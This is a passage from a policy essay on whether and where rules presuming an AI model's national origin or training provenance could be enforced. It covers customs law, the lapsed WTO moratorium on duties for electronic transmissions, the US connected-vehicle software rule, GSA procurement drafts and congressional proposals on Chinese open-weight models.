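Even complete logs could show only that certain accounts collected Claude's answers, and perhaps who controlled those accounts, not whether a developer trained a particular model on the answers or how much the model gained. That evidence would be in the developer's training files, where an examiner could search for the exchanges in Anthropic's logs. Anthropic made its accusation in a public statement and OpenAI in a memo to Congress, so neither had to meet a standard of proof, and neither audience could order a company in China to open its files.

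## Where could a provenance presumption be enforced?

A presumption needs a checkpoint where refusal has consequences. U.S. Customs and Border Protection can refuse a shipment of shirts at the port, but model weights usually arrive as a download, which customs officers don't see. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. An office connection of one gigabit per second can download that from abroad in about 19 minutes.

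### Are weights goods?

Section 307 of the Tariff Act, the forced-labour ban, covers "goods, wares, articles, and merchandise". It is unsettled whether a file counts as any of these, but the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in patent and customs cases, has interpreted "articles" in section 337 of the same act, which lets the International Trade Commission (ITC) act against imports that infringe patents.

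In the case, Align Technology, which makes Invisalign dental aligners, complained that its competitor ClearCorrect was infringing its patents. According to the National Law Review's *Federal Circuit Panel Decision 2-1 Reverses US International Trade Commission*, ClearCorrect was accused of sending American patients' dental data to Pakistan for processing and bringing the results back to make aligners in the United States. Only data crossed the border, but the ITC decided that it had power over that data.

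In November 2015 the Federal Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one in *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. ITC*. The majority held that "articles" means "material things". It conceded that electronic transmissions have some physical properties, since even an electron has mass, but thought common sense could distinguish them from material things. The full court later declined to rehear the case (Beise, 2016).

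*ClearCorrect* does not decide what section 307 means. Section 307 has a longer list of nouns and a different purpose, and a lawyer could argue that "merchandise" includes anything people buy and sell. But courts usually give a word the same meaning throughout a statute, the other nouns also ordinarily refer to physical things, and the same court would hear the appeal. The ITC lost in 2015 even though judges then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, so CBP could not rely on it. CBP would therefore probably fail if it tried to stop a download under section 307, although a hard drive containing the same 140 gigabytes is plainly an article.

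Congress could write a new statute that covers downloads. It would still have to find someone to do the checking.

### The lapsed moratorium on duties

From 1998, World Trade Organization (WTO) members repeatedly promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, including software. That promise expired for the first time on 30 March 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). The Office of the US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blamed Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030.

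The United States and several other countries then agreed to keep transmissions duty-free among themselves. *General Council chair outlines next steps to build on momentum*, a WTO notice reposted by the Shanghai university SUFE, dates that arrangement from 8 May. Geneva Watch's *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting* (2026) reported that Turkey dropped its opposition to a temporary extension that month but Brazil did not, and that members postponed the decision to July. IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026), published that July, still described the moratorium as lapsed.

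Governments outside such agreements are now freer to tax downloads. This has a limited effect on provenance enforcement, because the moratorium covered duties, not bans. A government that taxed downloads would need records of who was downloading what, and it could use them to check provenance. But a duty is normally a percentage of the price, and open-weight models are usually free to download.

### Four other checkpoints

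A legislature could instead put the check at a point where someone sells or uses the model.

| Checkpoint | Who has to answer | What they could file | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government procurement | The contractor | A list of models and attestations from suppliers | The contract |
| EU market access | The model's provider | The training summary and technical documents the AI Act already requires | Fines, or removal from the EU market |
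| Cloud and model-hosting services | The host, and whoever uploads the model | A hash of the weights and a statement of any parent models | Customers and easy distribution |
| Imported products containing a model | The manufacturer or importer | A declaration and a list of software components | Sales of the product |

The EU checkpoint would suit a presumption about training data or computation, since providers already file documents on both. But the AI Act does not classify models by their developers' nationality, and a developer that posts its weights for free and has no European business loses little if the Commission orders it out of the market.

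A hosting service can check many models in one place, and it has their weights, so it can compare them with the weights of earlier models. But it knows only what the uploader tells it about the training. If it refuses a model, the uploader can go to another host, perhaps in another country.

Procurement and imported products look more promising, because a contractor wants to be paid and nobody can download a car.

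### An origin rule for software in cars

The United States already has an origin rule for software in cars, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also licenses chip exports, issued the rule because it was concerned that China or Russia might extract data from cars or operate them remotely.

The rule covers two systems in passenger vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds: the one that drives the car automatically, and the one that connects it to mobile networks and other radio links. *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), in the government's online compilation of regulations (eCFR), contains the current text. Manufacturers may not knowingly import or sell a car if a company under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction designed, developed, made or supplied the software for either system. Control includes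 the power to direct a company through a large minority of votes, board seats or a contract, even if nobody has used that power. The citizenship of individual engineers does not trigger the ban by itself. A manufacturer under Chinese or Russian control may not sell cars with either system, whoever wrote the software.

Suppose the American subsidiary of a German carmaker wants to import its first 2028 models on 1 September 2027, and their driving system includes an AI model. By 3 July, 60 days earlier, the subsidiary has to send BIS a declaration of conformity, which

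- identifies the cars by make, model, trim and serial numbers;
- certifies that no company with the forbidden links designed, developed, made or supplied the software;
- certifies that the subsidiary has investigated this, and that it or a named third party has records of the author, date, component name and supplier of every proprietary addition; and
- certifies that the subsidiary has taken "all possible measures" to ensure that suppliers will provide their documents if BIS requests them.

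An authorised officer signs the declaration as accurate to the best of their knowledge, and deliberately lying in it is a crime. The subsidiary has to send the underlying records only if BIS requests them, and BIS chooses which declarations to verify. For ten years, the subsidiary must correct any material error within 60 days of discovering it. In later years it can simply confirm that nothing material has changed.

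DLA Piper (2026) gives 17 March 2026 as the start date for compliance. The software ban starts with model year 2027. The hardware ban starts with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year.

The rule contains no presumption. BIS can punish a carmaker only for a "knowing" violation, which includes ignoring a high probability of a violation or deliberately avoiding the facts. If a supplier deceived the German company despite a careful investigation, the company would probably not be liable, whereas an American importer can lose a shipment of shirts without knowing where the cotton was grown. But the carmaker has to investigate every new car model before anyone suspects a violation. In effect, it performs an applicability review in advance and keeps the records itself.

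The ban does not apply to firmware, meaning software written specifically to control one hardware device. It also exempts components that existed before 17 March 2026, unless a company with the forbidden links alters them after that date. BIS has issued three general authorizations for certain transactions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Ban on Connected Vehicles Narrowed with General Authorizations*. A company not covered by these can apply for a specific authorization by disclosing the Chinese or Russian link and explaining how it would limit foreign access to the software. BIS normally decides within 90 days, and the company has 45 days to appeal.

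The exemption for open-source software matters most for AI. It covers software whose complete, human-readable source code anyone may use, study, change and pass on, unless a company modifies the code for proprietary purposes and does not share the result. An open-weight model fits this definition poorly because its weights are not readable source code, and its developer may not have published the training code or data. If the German carmaker fine-tuned a Chinese open-weight model and kept its version private, its claim to the exemption would be even weaker. The definition does not mention weights, so a cautious manufacturer would request an advisory opinion from BIS.

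The required records also don't cover what a model was trained on, only who wrote and supplied each component. If the carmaker trained its driving model from scratch in Munich on the outputs of a Chinese model, it could probably sign the declaration honestly.

### What government buyers require

Some governments already exclude models by name. Texas and New York barred DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025, and that December Congress ordered the Pentagon to exclude DeepSeek's AI from its systems. A ban on a named developer's products is simple to apply and requires no proof. But a contractor may buy a renamed derivative without realising that it contains a banned model.

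The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, proposed a broader rule in March 2026. Its draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have allowed contractors to use "only American AI Systems" and prohibited components that non-American entities made, developed or controlled. It would also have required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, every AI system they used. Kramarczyk and Robbins report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* that industry immediately criticized the draft, partly because the prohibition covered open-source data and research.

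GSA replaced the flat ban in June. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the new version covers only large language models that process government data. Contractors would have to "maximize" their use of models that an American company develops and operates, provided no foreign government can compel the company to compromise them. No entity under an adversary government's control may develop or operate the core model. Incidental foreign components, such as open-source code, are acceptable if they create no security risk or foreign control. The clause does not apply to a language model inside a common commercial product such as a word processor, so a Chinese model could still be used in a government office as part of such a product.

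A contractor would have to show that everyone in its supply chain complies, either by writing the same duties into its contracts with them or by collecting attestations. It would have to report any violation within 72 hours of learning of it and give 30 days' notice before changing models. The government could suspend a system or end the contract. If it ended the contract because the contractor had ignored a written warning, the contractor would also owe part of the cost of removing the system. The contractor would bear the burden of proof from the start, without any triggering event, but could meet it with the kind of signed statement that CBP distrusts.

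The clause is a draft. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments until 3 August 2026 and said the agency was gathering feedback before deciding how to proceed.

Two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want to go further. They published a report on Chinese open-weight models on 20 November 2026, after an inquiry that began in April. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) covers the models' origin, data and training, possible unauthorised distillation, and how companies acquire them. The committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

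In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee find that American companies already use Chinese models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The chairmen compare this with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They expect a model's derivatives to be far harder to find than radios on a mast.

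Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen made 12 recommendations, including a standard for where companies get their models, an AI bill of materials, and a bar on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want an American open-weight initiative and systematic testing of Chinese models. None of these recommendations is law. To enforce a bar, the government could name the prohibited models itself, as in the ban on DeepSeek, or require every supplier to certify its own, as under the vehicle rule. The bill of materials would be much more useful under the second approach, because suppliers could check it before certifying.

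Congress also has a milder option. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

### Objections to excluding models by provenance

A presumption can change which models a bank, a carmaker or a federal contractor installs, because these companies have something to lose and their customers or regulators can inspect them. A contractor could still hide a Chinese model under a new name, but tests that identify a parent model make this riskier if the buyer has a right to run them. Some users are out of reach, since anyone can copy an open-weight model. The House report describes attacks on South Korean banks in September and October 2026 in which the intruder reportedly used a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. No procurement officer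 could have prevented that. The ease of copying is therefore a sound objection to rules meant to keep a model out of a country altogether.

Small and open-source developers present a harder problem. PSC, an association of government contractors, welcomed GSA's move to risk-based screening but called the duties the clause passes down the supply chain unworkable for open-weight developers (PSC, 2026). A university group that posts a model online has no contract with the companies that download it and earns nothing from them, so it has no reason to sign their forms. A contractor might then avoid the group's model even if its provenance is excellent.

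The duty could fall on the company that sells the finished system, which could be allowed to use published records and its own tests in place of the developer's signature. Another option is an exemption like the one for open-source software in cars. But exempting all open-weight models would also exempt the Chinese models that worry the chairmen, since most of those are open-weight. A narrower exemption would cover only developers that publish their training code and data along with their weights, and would reward developers whose claims outsiders can check.

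Origin rules can also be a cover for protectionism. GSA's March draft would have excluded French models as well as Chinese ones, although few people in Washington regard France as an adversary, and the June version still favours companies incorporated in the United States. WTO law has exceptions for national security and for governments' own purchases, so such rules may be legal, but they may still provoke retaliation. According to the House report, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

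A provenance rule is easier to defend if it applies to everyone, as the EU's forced-labour ban does. A legislature could require American and foreign developers to document their training data in the same way. Defenders of a rule meant to exclude Chinese companies cannot argue that it treats everyone alike, so they have to argue that the security risk is real.

Developers also fear that proving provenance will expose their trade secrets. The vehicle rule lets a supplier send confidential documents directly to BIS, so that the carmaker never sees them. GSA's draft would not require contractors to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets even to the government. That protects developers well, but it withholds the best evidence of a model's ancestry, since comparing weights is much more reliable than comparing answers. If neither the buyer nor an examiner can see the weights, the buyer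 must rely on attestations. An independent examiner could compare the weights and report only the result, which would protect most of the secret. A government could reasonably require such an examination for sensitive contracts.

The last objection is that a model's origin is a poor guide to its risk. A Chinese open-weight model running on a company's own servers in Ohio doesn't have to send any data to China, and an American model can be badly secured. Critics argue that if the government is worried about what a model does, it should test the model.

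The chairmen say that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If so, a model's origin is useful evidence where testing fails. How useful it is depends on flaw rates that nobody has published. If 2% of models from one country contained a hidden flaw, compared with 0.5% of models from elsewhere, the first group would be four times as likely to be flawed, but 98 of every 100 models that a ban excluded would not have the flaw. Excluding them may be acceptable for software that controls a power grid, where alternatives exist and one failure could be disastrous, but it is not worthwhile for a chatbot that helps guests find a restaurant.

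A legislature could adopt a compromise modeled on the vehicle rule's specific authorizations. Chinese origin would trigger a presumption of risk, which the supplier could rebut by showing, for example, that the model runs on an isolated machine and that independent engineers have tested it. The supplier could do this with evidence it has about the system it is selling, and would not have to prove anything about a training run in Hangzhou, for which it has no evidence.

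This objection does not apply when the wrong lies in the origin itself. Someone who refuses a shirt made with forced labour objects to the labour, and is not using it as a proxy for the shirt's quality. Similarly, if a developer trained a model on pirated novels, the novelists have a complaint even if the model passes every security test.
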